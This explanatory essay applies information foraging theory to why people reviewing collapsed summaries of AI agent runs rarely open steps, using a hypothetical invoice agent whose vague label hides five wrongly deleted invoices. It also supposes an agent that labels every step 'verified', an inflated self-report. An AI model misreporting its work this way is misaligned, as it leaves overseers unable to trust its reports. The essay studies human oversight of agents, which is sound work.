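# Information scent in collapsed summaries of AI agent runs, and why reviewers stop at the top level

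## Opening a step or stopping at its label

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running code or operating a web browser, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. A *run* is everything the agent did on one task, from the request to the final result. A reviewer then has to accept that result or send it back. The reviewer is often the person who made the request, and may well have been doing something else while the agent worked.

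The raw record of a run is long. A coding agent's record includes its tool calls, their arguments and results, and a running commentary, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper about agents' accounts of their own work. An agent that browses the web adds screenshots. Much of this has no bearing on whether the result is right. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, points out that a complete log gives dead ends, failed clicks and routine navigation as much space as everything else, so users struggle to find what deserves their attention. The search uses up attention they meant to save by handing over the task.

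Runs have also grown longer. In February 2026, Boris Cherny of the team behind Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code defended a shorter default display on the forum Hacker News, under the name bcherny. About a year earlier, the agent could work alone for less than thirty seconds before it went off course. By then it often ran for minutes or hours, sometimes days, and users found the output overwhelming. The team chose progressive disclosure, which shows a little at first and reveals the rest at a keypress.

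These displays group a run's actions into *steps* and show each step as a one-line *label*, with its details hidden. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in Magentic-UI, a research system for agents that use a browser. When the user collapses a step of the plan, a summary replaces its actions. Opening the step brings the actions back, some with an icon that leads to the matching screenshot. A final answer appears once the run is over. That answer and the list of labels make up the *top level*, which is all a reviewer sees before opening anything.

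After reading a label, a reviewer can move on, open the step, go further down to the evidence for a single action, or come back later. While a run is still going, Magentic-UI also lets the user edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. But as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note, a user has to find a problem before correcting it. Once the run has ended, most of the reviewer's job is finding *faults*, meaning anything in a step that would change the reviewer's verdict on the run. A typing error in the agent's notes is not a fault if the reviewer would have approved the run anyway.

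### Twelve labels and five missing invoices

Suppose that an accountant asks an agent to reconcile a quarter's supplier invoices with the company's ledger. The agent has to check that every invoice has a matching entry in the books, and report any that do not. It finishes in 12 steps. The accountant comes back to a final result, "All invoices for the quarter match the ledger. No differences found", and under it this list:

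1. Planned the reconciliation
2. Found the quarter's invoice files
3. Read the invoices into a table
4. Fixed an error while loading the ledger
5. Standardized dates and supplier names
6. Converted foreign invoices to dollars
7. Cleaned up invoice data
8. Matched invoices to ledger entries
9. Checked for unmatched items
10. Compared totals by supplier
11. Wrote the reconciliation report
12. Saved the report and working files

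In step 7, the agent deleted 43 rows from its table as duplicates. It had treated two rows as the same invoice whenever the supplier and amount matched. This was correct for 38 of the rows, because the same invoice had arrived twice. The other five were separate invoices for repeat orders at the same price, each with its own invoice number, and nobody had entered them in the ledger.

The company owes money on five invoices that its books do not show, which is the kind of error a reconciliation is meant to catch. But because the rows for those invoices were gone, every remaining invoice matched an entry in step 8, there were no unmatched items in step 9, and the supplier totals agreed in step 10. The fault made the top level look better, since without it the final result would have shown five differences and given the accountant a reason to investigate.

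The label of step 7 contains nothing false, since the agent did clean up the invoice data, though imperfectly. If the accountant opened the step, they would find the 43 deleted rows with their invoice numbers. Comparing the numbers would show that five of the "duplicates" were not duplicates, but the accountant might look at the list and close it without comparing them. Step 4 has the alarming word in its label, but its details are minor. The ledger file used an unexpected date format, and the second attempt to load it worked.

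### Foraging for information

People have more to read than time to read it, and a reviewer deciding whether to open step 7 faces a small version of that problem. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, studied how people divide their time, using an idea from biology. Optimal foraging theory explains how animals hunt and graze in terms of which habits bring in the most energy for the time they take. Information foraging theory replaces energy with useful information. The person searching is the forager, or predator, and the information is the prey. The forager weighs the information's expected value against the time and effort needed to reach and extract it.

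Two of the models Pirolli and Card adopted matter here. The first, the diet model, deals with which items a forager should take. An item's profitability is the gain the forager expects from it divided by the time it takes to handle. The forager does best to rank items by profitability and go down the ranking only as long as the next item's profitability is at least the average rate of gain from the better ones, because time spent on a poor item can't be spent on good ones. A little surprisingly, how often a poor item turns up doesn't affect whether it is worth taking. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which doesn't become worth reading when more of it arrives. Similarly, a long list of routine steps gives a reviewer no reason to open them.

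The patch model deals with when to leave a patch. Information tends to come in patches, such as a folder, a website or a page of search results, and a patch usually yields less the longer one stays. The forager should leave when the yield drops to the average rate across the whole environment, counting the time spent moving between patches. A forager in richer surroundings should therefore leave sooner. Patches can also contain smaller patches, as the accountant's list of labels contains the steps that can be opened. An accountant with forty other runs in the queue has a better reason to leave the list early than one with a free afternoon, even if both care equally about the books.

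Pirolli and Card state that the value of information depends on the task it is needed for, not on the document alone, and often consists in how much it improves the result of that task. The 43 deleted rows are worth a great deal to the accountant, because knowing about them would turn an approval into a rejection, but they are worth nothing to an engineer who wants to know how fast the agent works.

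The foraging analogy is imperfect because reviewers look for problems that are usually absent. In the examples Pirolli and Card use to illustrate the theory, people collect relevant documents, and every document found counts as a gain. An animal that overlooks its prey goes hungry and may learn from the mistake, but an accountant who overlooks the five invoices notices no difference at the time from approving a clean run. The consequences come later, and people may never connect them to the review.

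### Cues on the screen, scent in the reader's head

Foragers decide before they can see what they will get. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) therefore adds models of *information scent* to its patch and diet models, to describe how people judge the value of distant information from nearby cues. The standard definition comes from *Information Scent as a Driver of Web Behavior Graphs* (Card, Pirolli and colleagues, 2001), which describes scent as the "(imperfect) perception of the value, cost, or access path" of a source, obtained from nearby cues. On a web page, these cues include link text, images, the headings above them and the page layout.

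Scent is a reader's perception of the *cues* on the screen, but the literature uses the term loosely. Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, used "scent" for the on-screen text itself. The browser in that study typically had to convey the sense of 100,000 documents in four lines of text, a harsher compression than most step labels. Even the 2001 paper, which defines scent as a perception, later describes links as delivering it. The loose usage does little harm until someone has to fix a summary, because a designer can change only the cues and hope that the scent changes too.

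The same cue also has different scents for different readers. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) applied the theory to people trying to understand what they took to be an AI player in a video game. They stress that foragers act on perceived value and perceived cost. Foragers base these perceptions on the cues in front of them and on experience with similar places, and they are often wrong. To most people, "Cleaned up invoice data" will suggest stray spaces and inconsistent capitals. An accountant who once lost a week because a cleaning script removed too much may think of deleted rows.

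The reader predicts what a step contains from the words in its label. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, describe someone who wants information on medical treatments for cancer and meets a link containing the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". None of these is the word the person had in mind, but the link seems promising because they have appeared with that word in the person's past experience. Fu and Pirolli built a computational model on such associations. Most readers have seen "cleaned up" used of many harmless things and hardly ever near "unpaid invoice", so step 7 has almost no scent of the one thing the accountant would want to know.

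Scent also includes the effort a reader expects a step to take. If the reader expects a screenful of code behind the label, the step looks like a lot of work. A label in small gray type may not look like something that opens at all.

Some Claude Code users made a similar complaint in the thread bcherny had started. The shorter display showed a count, such as "Read 4 files", instead of the names of the files the agent had read. One user asked what useful information this gave and suggested that a spinning icon would do as well. Another, who worked across a large codebase, wanted to see the file paths in the first three seconds, so they could check that the agent was looking in the right part of the code before they turned to other work. Both cues take up about a line, but only the path looks different when the agent has gone to the wrong place.

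### Good enough

Foraging theory is used to calculate which choices would be worthwhile, but Pirolli and Card never assumed that people make these calculations. They meant their models to describe the best available adaptation, and thought a more successful hypothesis about humans was that they settle for what is good enough.

That hypothesis came from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, attacked the "economic man" of textbooks, who knows all the options and computes the best one. In his example, a person selling a house has decided that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before the next one comes. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000, without working out the odds of a higher one later. In a 1956 sequel, Simon used the word "satisfice" for this kind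 of choice. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described *satisficing* as ending the search at the first alternative that meets one's level of aspiration. He saw its chief merit in how little it asks of people, who need not estimate what further search would require or bring, as a forager in the optimal models must.

The idea also applies to reviewing, but while a seller can see the actual price, a reviewer has to judge whether a run is good enough from an estimate based on the final result and the labels. Simon's paper also contains a stricter rule than the slogan suggests: choose an action only if *all* its possible outcomes are satisfactory. Approving the invoice run without opening step 7 fails that test, because one possible outcome is that five suppliers go unpaid. An accountant who approves it anyway has either lowered the standard or, more likely, never thought of that outcome. Simon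 set aside the difference between possible outcomes and the ones a person perceives, as unnecessary for the moment, but that difference is most of the problem when reviewing collapsed steps.

Levels of aspiration also rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Under Simon's principle, a string of clean runs ought to make reviewers pickier about how good a run must be. The principle does not cover how much evidence they want before they believe that a run is good, so it does not imply that they grow lax after a string of clean runs.

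### Three decisions that look alike

Suppose the accountant approves the invoice run without opening a single step. The phrase "stopped at the top level" would cover decisions that have different causes.

One is to leave a particular step closed, which is a diet decision about a single label. For example, the accountant reads "Cleaned up invoice data", gets little scent from it and goes on to step 8. This may be reasonable, depending on how likely a fault is, how much harm missing it would do and how long a look would take, all of which one can quantify.

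Stopping partway through the list is a patch decision. The accountant has read four or five dull labels, expects more of the same and leaves. The label of step 7 doesn't affect this decision, because the accountant never got to it. The decision depended on how useful the earlier labels were and how appealing the alternatives were.

Approving the run is part of the larger task that the foraging serves, and it does not follow from the other two. A person can stop reading and still withhold approval, ask the agent what it removed, or count the invoice files and compare the number with the table. Approval can also come first, as when someone is satisfied by "No differences found" and only then skims the labels. In interviews that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites, seventeen developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rules of thumb. A person who works like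 that must at some point approve a good deal that they have not seen.

Sensible decisions about single steps can also lead to an unwise approval. The accountant may be right that each of the twelve steps, on its own, isn't worth opening. But the approval covers all twelve, and a fault is more likely somewhere among twelve closed steps than in any particular one.

Click records are the same in all these cases, because the accountant opened nothing, but the remedies differ. A better label for step 7, such as "Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates", would help an accountant who reads as far as line 7. If the accountant gives up at line 5, the step would have to appear higher in the list or start open. An accountant who is already satisfied with the final result will probably need to see the 43 rows mentioned there.

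## When opening a step is worth the time

The accountant saved about a minute by leaving step 7 closed, but missed five unpaid invoices. In hindsight, opening the step would have been well worth the time. But the accountant had only the label to judge by, and most steps called "Cleaned up invoice data" probably contain nothing more serious than a few reformatted dates.

One way to judge whether information is worth getting is to estimate how much it would improve the outcome, then subtract the time and effort needed to get it. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a report for Canada's defense research agency, gives Pirolli's example of a shopper who is about to buy a product but finds it cheaper elsewhere through a price comparison site. Visiting the site was worth the money saved, minus the value of the time and effort spent.

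A reviewer can't tell in advance whether a step will change anything, so the calculation needs probabilities. Four quantities go into it:

- *p*, the chance that the step contains a fault, given its label
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer spots the fault once the step is open
- *L*, the cost of missing the fault, over and above the cost of fixing it now
- *c*, the cost of opening the step and examining it

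If the reviewer leaves the step closed, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If they open it, they pay *c* for certain, and they still lose *L* if there is a fault and they overlook it, which happens with probability *p* × (1 − *d*). Opening is the better choice when *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

This is value-of-information reasoning applied to collapsed steps. It describes when opening a step would be worth the time, not what reviewers actually do, and the figures that follow are made up for illustration. It also leaves out false alarms, where a reviewer opens a sound step and sends the run back unnecessarily.

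Suppose that 2% of steps like step 7 contain a fault. An accountant who opens a faulty step spots the fault 80% of the time, a missed fault takes an extra hour to sort out later, and opening a step takes one minute. Opening the step then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes later, slightly less than the minute it takes. The break-even chance of a fault is *c* / (*d* × *L*), or 1/48, which is about 2.1%. The accountant should therefore leave the step closed, though opening it would waste only about two seconds on average. If a missed fault took a full eight-hour day to sort out, the break-even chance would drop to about 0.3%, and the accountant should open all twelve steps.

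### What a label does to the odds

The 2% is an estimate for data-cleaning steps in general. A label changes that estimate only if the agent uses it at different rates on faulty and sound steps. The *likelihood ratio* of a label is the share of faulty steps that have it divided by the share of sound steps that have it.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 data-cleaning steps are faulty, and the labels mention deleted rows on 10 of the 20 faulty steps and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Those rates are 50% and 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Of the 108 steps with such a label, 10 are faulty, so a step with that label has a 9.3% chance of being faulty, compared with 2% for all steps. In general, the odds of a fault after reading the label are the odds before reading it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Fu and Pirolli built similar arithmetic into their model of web users, in which the strength of association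 between a word and a reader's goal represents the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

Here is what three possible labels would do for step 7:

| Label | Assumed likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault | Expected saving from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned up invoice data | 1 | 2.0% | 0.96 minutes |
| Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates | 5 | 9.3% | 4.4 minutes |
| Cleaned and verified invoice data | 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.5 minutes |

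With the second label, a one-minute look saves 4.4 minutes on average, so the accountant should open the step. The details behind the label are the same as before. (Finding a label's real ratio takes a collection of runs whose faults someone already knows.)

The third label is reassuring, and the reassurance is justified on average if the agent writes "verified" half as often on faulty steps as on sound ones. If the agent writes "verified" on everything, the true ratio is 1, but a trusting reader still treats it as 0.5. At a starting estimate of 2%, this does no harm because the step would have stayed closed anyway. But if the accountant knows that deduplication is risky and starts from 4%, opening the step would save 1.9 minutes. The word "verified" lowers their estimate to just under the break-even point, so they skip a step they should have opened.

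Labels can also affect *d*. An accountant who opens a step labeled "Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates" knows to ask whether the rows were duplicates. If the label is "Cleaned up invoice data", the same accountant may scroll past those rows without comparing the invoice numbers.

### Twelve closed steps and one approval

If each of the twelve steps has an independent 2% chance of a fault, the chance that the whole run has no faults is 0.98^12, or 78.5%. No single step is worth opening, even though more than a fifth of such runs contain at least one fault.

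Opening all twelve steps would take 12 minutes and save about 11.5. If opening steps were the only way to reduce the risk, and a fault really wasted an hour, the accountant would be right to accept it. But they would be wrong to treat "not worth opening" as "probably fine", because after skipping every step they have the same 78.5% confidence in the run as before they started. A company that wanted 95% of its approved runs to be sound would need the chance of a fault in each step to be about 0.4%, or would need reviewers to open steps even when that takes more time than it saves at an hour per fault.

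The accountant could also reduce the risk by counting the invoice files and comparing the total with the number of rows in the final table. If this took three minutes and exposed half of all faulty runs, it would save about six and a half minutes on average, because one check covers many steps. The step-by-step rule leaves out this option because it applies to each label separately.

### A queue of other runs

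So far the accountant's minute has had no better use. Foraging theory puts a price on the alternatives. In the diet model, a forager who takes only one kind of item gains at the rate

*R* = λ*g* / (1 + λ*h*)

where λ is how often the item turns up per minute of searching, *g* is the gain from it and *h* is the time it takes to handle. A less profitable kind of item has to match this rate to be worth taking.

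Bryant retells another of Pirolli's examples, about a woman who runs a small business by email. Every order earns her $10. One junk email in a hundred saves her $10, so junk is worth an average of 10 cents a message. Any message takes a minute to read. When she gets an order every four hours, reading only orders earns about 4 cents a minute, so she should read the junk as well. When orders arrive hourly, reading only orders earns about 16 cents a minute, so she should ignore the junk, even though its value hasn't changed.

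For a reviewer, the gain from opening a step is *p* × *d* × *L* and the handling time is *c*. If each minute spent elsewhere could save *R* minutes, the step is worth opening only when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* × *R*. When some steps in a queue get clear labels that point to likely faults, *R* goes up, and reviewers should become choosier about everything else. This is awkward for designers, because a faulty step that keeps its vague label is then less worth opening than it was when all the labels were vague.

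In the diet model, a forager should also take items of a given profitability every time or not at all, which Pirolli and Card call the zero-one rule. So when twelve steps have equally vague labels, the model doesn't justify opening three or four to be safe. Adding a second reviewer who reasons from the same numbers doesn't help, because that person will leave the same steps closed.

Under the patch model, a reviewer leaves a run once its yield drops to the overall average. This rule comes from the ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem.

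Suppose the accountant spends two minutes on each run in the queue reading the request, the result and the labels before opening any steps. They then open the most promising steps first, at a minute each, and the first four save an expected 8, 4, 2 and 1 minutes. Leaving after one step saves 8 minutes for 3 spent, or 2.7 per minute. Leaving after two saves 12 for 4, or 3 per minute. The rate falls to 2.8 after three steps and 2.5 after four. The accountant should therefore open two steps in each run and move on, even though the third would save two minutes and take only one. If the initial reading took six minutes, they should open three, because moving to a new run would take longer.

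At a rate of three minutes saved per minute spent, the break-even chance of a fault triples from 2.1% to about 6%. The label about 43 deleted rows is still above that, at 9.3%, but any label with a ratio below about 3.3 would not be.

This argument for leaving early holds only if returns diminish, and they may not when steps are listed in the order they happened. Pirolli and Card made a similar point about a document browser that mixed relevant and irrelevant titles at random, so the yield from scanning the list stayed constant. Sorting the titles by likely relevance would put most of the gain at the top, which would raise the overall rate of gain and shorten the best time to spend on the list. With twelve equally vague labels, the yield from opening steps is also constant, so the accountant should open all of them or none. Stopping halfway makes sense only if the accountant has learned something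 about the later steps from the early ones.

### When the chance of a fault is a guess

*Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lists among the diet model's assumptions that the forager is "completely informed". This means that it knows the value, handling time and frequency of each kind of prey, recognizes each kind on sight, and does not use anything it learns while foraging. Reviewers of agent runs are far from meeting this assumption.

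The number they are least likely to know is *p*. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI use, assumes that people may have seen an AI's overall benchmark scores but can't observe how reliable it is on the task in front of them. The accountant may have heard that the agent does well on bookkeeping tests, but can infer little from that about how it treats two orders from the same supplier at the same price.

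The rule still works when *p* is unknown, because the expected saving depends only on the average of the possible values. That average can be well above the most likely value. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the agent is good at spotting duplicates, with a fault in 0.5% of such steps, and a one-in-four chance that it is bad at it, with a fault in 8%. The average is about 2.4%, so the step is worth opening, but an accountant who considers only the more likely case would leave it closed. Opening a step unnecessarily also wastes at most a minute, while skipping one with an 8% chance of a fault gives up an expected saving of almost three.

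Faults may also cluster. An agent that misunderstands the request could go wrong in several places, while a run on a simple task might have no faults. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of a fault in a tenth of runs, and the rest have no faults. The average is still 2% per step, but only about 9% of runs contain a fault, instead of 21.5%.

Clustering also makes the first look worth more. If the accountant opens one step and finds a fault, they know the run is bad, and opening each of the other eleven steps becomes worthwhile, with a net saving of 8.6 minutes per step. This assumes that each fault does its own damage and would survive if the accountant sent the run back for the first one alone. The chance of finding a fault this way is only 1.6%, but it adds about a minute and a half to the expected value of the first look, enough to make that look worthwhile even when the label gives no information.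 A first look is also worth more when the agent is new and the reviewer hasn't learned its habits. The simple rule counts only what the reviewer learns about the opened step itself, so it recommends too little opening in both cases.

### Who pays for a missed fault

In the invoice example, the accountant may not be the one who loses the hour. If a colleague in accounts payable has to deal with the angry suppliers, the accountant might feel only a quarter of the loss. Their break-even point is then 8.3%, while the company's is still 2.1%. The company would want any step between those two figures opened, but a sensible accountant would leave it closed. If the accountant bears a tenth of the loss, their break-even point is about 21%, and even "Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates" isn't worth a minute of their time.

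Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. The worker's gain from checking has nearly the same form as the opening rule: the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of detecting the error, times the value to the worker of correcting it (less the effort of redoing the task), minus the effort of checking. The institution usually has more at stake than the worker, so even workers who are unbiased and judge the AI accurately can check less than the institution would like. Workers who overestimate the AI make this shortfall worse.

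The model also has sharp thresholds, so a small difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to check the work and the other to hand over everything unchecked. A more capable AI can lower the quality of the work, because it may lead people who are poor at spotting errors to delegate tasks they would have done better themselves.

As an illustration with real data, Huang and colleagues estimated the model's quantities for one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI's help. Checking took the clinician about 60% as long as diagnosing a case alone, and the estimated chance of detecting an AI error was 9%. With a *d* that low, a reviewer in the invoice example should open a step only if the chance of a fault is above 18%. The estimate is fragile because it rests on a one-case difference between the clinician with the AI, who got 15 of the 38 fully right, and the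 AI alone, which got 14. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the 80% assumed earlier, since people can spend a lot of time looking at an error without seeing it.

### Do people check when checking pays?

Experiments on AI advice offer some evidence on whether people respond to these trade-offs. Many earlier studies had found that explaining an AI's answers didn't reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong AI output. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that the explanations had been too much work to check. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that many will just accept the answer if checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

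In five studies, 731 people had to pick the correct one of a maze's four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong answers, in the largest mazes, which were slow to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. People who got written directions, which took more effort to follow, accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, instead of one cent, also reduced overreliance.

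These results fit the opening rule. Highlighting lowers *c*, the blue line also raises *d*, and the bonus raises *L*. But the studies did not vary how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show how people respond to *p*. The participants also had the evidence in front of them, so they didn't have to decide from a label whether to look for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low and the explanations were perfect. A wrong answer always came with a visible mistake, whereas the label of step 7 contains no such sign.

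A later study only partly fits the cost-benefit account. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group stood to lose a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer to decide, as the account would suggest, but accepted more wrong advice than the low-stakes group. Johnson suggests that the cases were hard to judge and that people under pressure fell back on the AI. If so, higher stakes led them to spend more time but did not make them better at spotting errors. The study is small, but it shows why *d* needs as much attention as *L*.

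Paying people to think for themselves has had mixed results too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rational person will accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, provided the gap in accuracy is smaller than the effort divided by the stakes. The study tested two bonuses on 180 people classifying distorted images under time pressure. A flat bonus for every correct answer people worked out themselves reduced the share of AI suggestions they accepted from 51% to 13%. But accuracy slipped from 64.3% to 63.2%, partly because many people chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. A bonus paid only where the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 65.3% overall, and from about 50% to 57% on images where people tend to do better than the AI. A company that paid its reviewers for every step they opened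 might likewise find that they open many steps without checking them carefully.

The opening rule also leaves out the influence of colleagues. In the simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people copy what they see others do. Making checks easier did not by itself reduce the harm from overreliance, because colleagues who used AI output unchecked influenced others as strongly as before. When people could see others checking, nearly everyone came to check. That outcome depends on how strongly the simulated people copy one another, but it suggests that a quicker way to open step 7 may not help much in an office where reviewers never see colleagues opening steps.

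## How people judge labels and decide to stop

The rule for opening a step requires estimates of the chance of a fault, the chance of spotting it, the loss it would cause and the effort of opening the step. Hardly anyone works these out while scanning twelve labels. People more quickly notice a few words and, after a while, stop reading. Psychologists have studied this mainly on the web, where clicks are recorded and a link relates to its page roughly as a label does to its step.

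SNIF-ACT, Fu and Pirolli's computational model of web users, simulates a person who has a goal, judges links by their words, and decides when to click and when to give up on a page.

### How words add up to scent

The model represents the person's goal as a handful of words. Every word in a link adds some activation to every goal word, and the amount depends on how strongly the person associates the two. The activation of goal word *i* is

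*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ × *S*ⱼᵢ

where the sum runs over the words *j* in the link. *B* is the goal word's starting level, *S* is the strength of association between the link word and the goal word, and *W* is the attention the person gives to the link word. The scent of the link is the total activation of all the goal words.

Fu and Pirolli calculated the association strengths by counting how often words occur near each other in large collections of text. *S* is approximately the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance, so a strength of 3 means about 20 times as often. *S* works as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and *B* is the logarithm of the odds before reading. Adding strengths to *B* therefore multiplies those odds by each ratio in turn, except that the attention weights shrink each ratio's effect. Because the strengths come from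 text, not clicks, comparing the model's predictions with people's clicks is a real test of the model.

In practice they set *B* to zero, because the goal stayed the same throughout each task. This doesn't affect which link is chosen, since *B* would add the same amount to every link. But *B* matters when a reviewer is deciding whether to open anything at all, because that decision depends heavily on the starting odds of a fault.

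The attention weight is *W* = 0.1 × e^(−0.2*n*), and the calculation below takes *n* to be a word's position in the link. Only this reading fits the accompanying text, which describes total attention leveling off, with almost no change after 20 words. The printed definition of *n*, the number of words in the link, would make total attention peak at five words and then decline.

Suppose the accountant's goal is the single word "missing". The strengths in this table are invented, and the calculation drops "up" and "as" because the model excludes filler words.

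| Label of step 7 | Word | Attention | Invented strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned up invoice data | cleaned | 0.082 | 0.5 | 0.041 |
| | invoice | 0.067 | 1.0 | 0.067 |
| | data | 0.055 | 1.0 | 0.055 |
| Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates | deleted | 0.082 | 3.0 | 0.246 |
| | 43 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| | invoice | 0.055 | 1.0 | 0.055 |
| | rows | 0.045 | 1.5 | 0.067 |
| | duplicates | 0.037 | 2.0 | 0.074 |

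The first label has a scent of 0.16 and the second 0.44. More than half of the second total comes from "deleted", partly because it is the first word; it would contribute only 0.135 as the fourth word. The number 43 adds nothing because it has no particular association with "missing". An accountant might well find it the most striking part of the label, since 43 is a lot of invoices, but word association can't capture that.

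The model chooses each link with a probability proportional to e^(scent/τ), where τ sets how random the choice is. At the value Fu and Pirolli used, τ = 1, it would choose the label with "deleted" over the other label 57% of the time. The margin is narrow because the invented scents are so small. Fu and Pirolli expected real scent values to lie between 0 and 200, and gaps on that scale would usually make the choice nearly certain.

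Association strengths describe how people in general use words, while the likelihood ratios in the previous section describe how one agent labels faulty and sound steps. People strongly associate "error" with things going wrong, so step 4, "Fixed an error while loading the ledger", has a strong scent. But if the agent reports fixing errors equally often on sound and faulty steps, the label's true likelihood ratio is still 1.

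### Read on, click or go back

The first version of the SNIF-ACT model evaluates every link on a page before choosing one. Fu and Pirolli compared its rankings with the clicks of four people who were looking for a set of movie posters and the date of a comedy show. Of the 91 links these people clicked, the model ranked 19 first on their pages and 15 second. But the participants also favored links near the top of the page, which this version can't explain because it evaluates every link before choosing.

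Version 2.0 therefore decides after each link. It compares three actions, and each has a utility that changes as the simulated user reads:

- **Read the next link:** (previous utility + scent of the latest link) / (1 + *N*)
- **Click the best link so far:** (previous utility + scent of the best link) / (1 + *k* + *N*)
- **Go back:** average scent of earlier pages − average scent of the links read on this page − cost of going back

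*N* is the number of links read before the latest one. The constant *k* keeps the utility of clicking low at the start of a page, and Fu and Pirolli set both *k* and the cost of going back to 5. The utilities go into the same choice formula as before, so the action with the highest utility is the most likely but not certain. As *N* grows, the utilities of reading and clicking both tend to shrink. But the utility of reading depends on the latest link and the utility of clicking depends on the best one, so clicking becomes more likely than reading once new links are much worse than the best.

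Their worked example is a page whose first five links have scents of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, with every later link at 2. Earlier pages averaged 10. Starting from utilities of zero, the equations give these values, with the chance of each action in brackets:

| Links read | Read the next | Click the best | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 (over 99%) | 1.7 (under 1%) | −5.0 (under 1%) |
| 3 | 5.0 (97%) | 1.5 (3%) | −3.0 (under 1%) |
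| 5 | 0.85 (40%) | 1.13 (53%) | −1.0 (6%) |
| 7 | 0.35 (28%) | 0.92 (49%) | 0.14 (23%) |
| 9 | 0.25 (23%) | 0.77 (38%) | 0.78 (39%) |

The simulated user nearly always keeps reading after each of the first few links. After the fifth, the most likely action is to click the best link so far, which is still the first. By the ninth, the page looks so much worse than earlier pages that going back is slightly more likely than any other action.

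Multiplying the chances of reading on gives the share of simulated users who reach each link. About 70% read the fifth link, 28% the sixth and 9% the seventh. If the label about deleted rows were seventh on such a page, 91% of users would never read it, however it was worded. The accountant's list differs from this page, and the scents are only illustrative, but the equations reproduce the patch decision described earlier, in which the dullness of labels 1 to 5 determines whether the user reads label 7.

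Earlier pages also affect whether the simulated user goes back. If those pages had averaged 4 instead of 10, going back would have a utility of about −5.2 after nine links, and the user would almost never do it. In the patch model, foragers likewise stay in a patch longer when their surroundings are poor.

### How well the model predicts people

Fu and Pirolli tested version 2.0 on 74 people, 30 of whom used Yahoo's help pages and 44 the internal website of a research center. Each site had eight tasks, such as finding the 2002 holiday schedule or working out how to stop spam, and participants were told not to use the search box. For each page, except the 30% with the fewest visits, the researchers compared how often participants and the model chose each link. Whenever the model left a participant's path, they put it back.

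R² is the share of the variation in people's choices that a model accounts for. The last row of the table shows a rival model in which position alone determines when the user stops reading and clicks.

| Model | Yahoo help | Research center |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | .91 | .69 |
| Version 1.0 | .62 | .35 |
| Position | .45 | .03 |

Most of the predictive power comes from scent, and adding a rule for stopping early greatly improves the predictions on both sites. Version 2.0 also predicted when people would go back, with an R² of .80 on the Yahoo site and .73 on the other.

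The links that version 1.0 got wrong explain why. Most of the links that people often clicked but the model didn't were early on the page. The model also clicked links with high scent that people didn't click, and most of these were near the bottom. People had settled for a reasonable link before they reached a better one.

Stopping early hurt participants on the hard tasks, and on four of the research center's tasks none of them found the right page. When Fu and Pirolli let the models navigate freely, version 2.0 failed on the same four every time, while version 1.0, which reads further than people do before choosing, succeeded in 7% to 24% of attempts. The right links had enough scent for anyone who read that far to follow them.

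Wrong choices also add more work when content sits several levels down. The number of pages people visit grows in proportion to the depth of the target if they always choose correctly, but exponentially if they follow more than one branch at each level. In a summary where steps open to show actions and actions open to show a screenshot, a reviewer who always chooses correctly reaches the evidence in three openings, while one who tries two items at every level could need 14.

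This applies only partly to lists of labels. The model evaluates links strictly in order, but Fu and Pirolli cite research by Blackmon and colleagues in which people scanned the headings first, picked a promising one and ignored everything not under it. Reviewers might do the same with a summary that groups its steps under headings. The model's associations also come from general text, but an accountant and an engineer will associate different things with "duplicates".

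### What counts as enough

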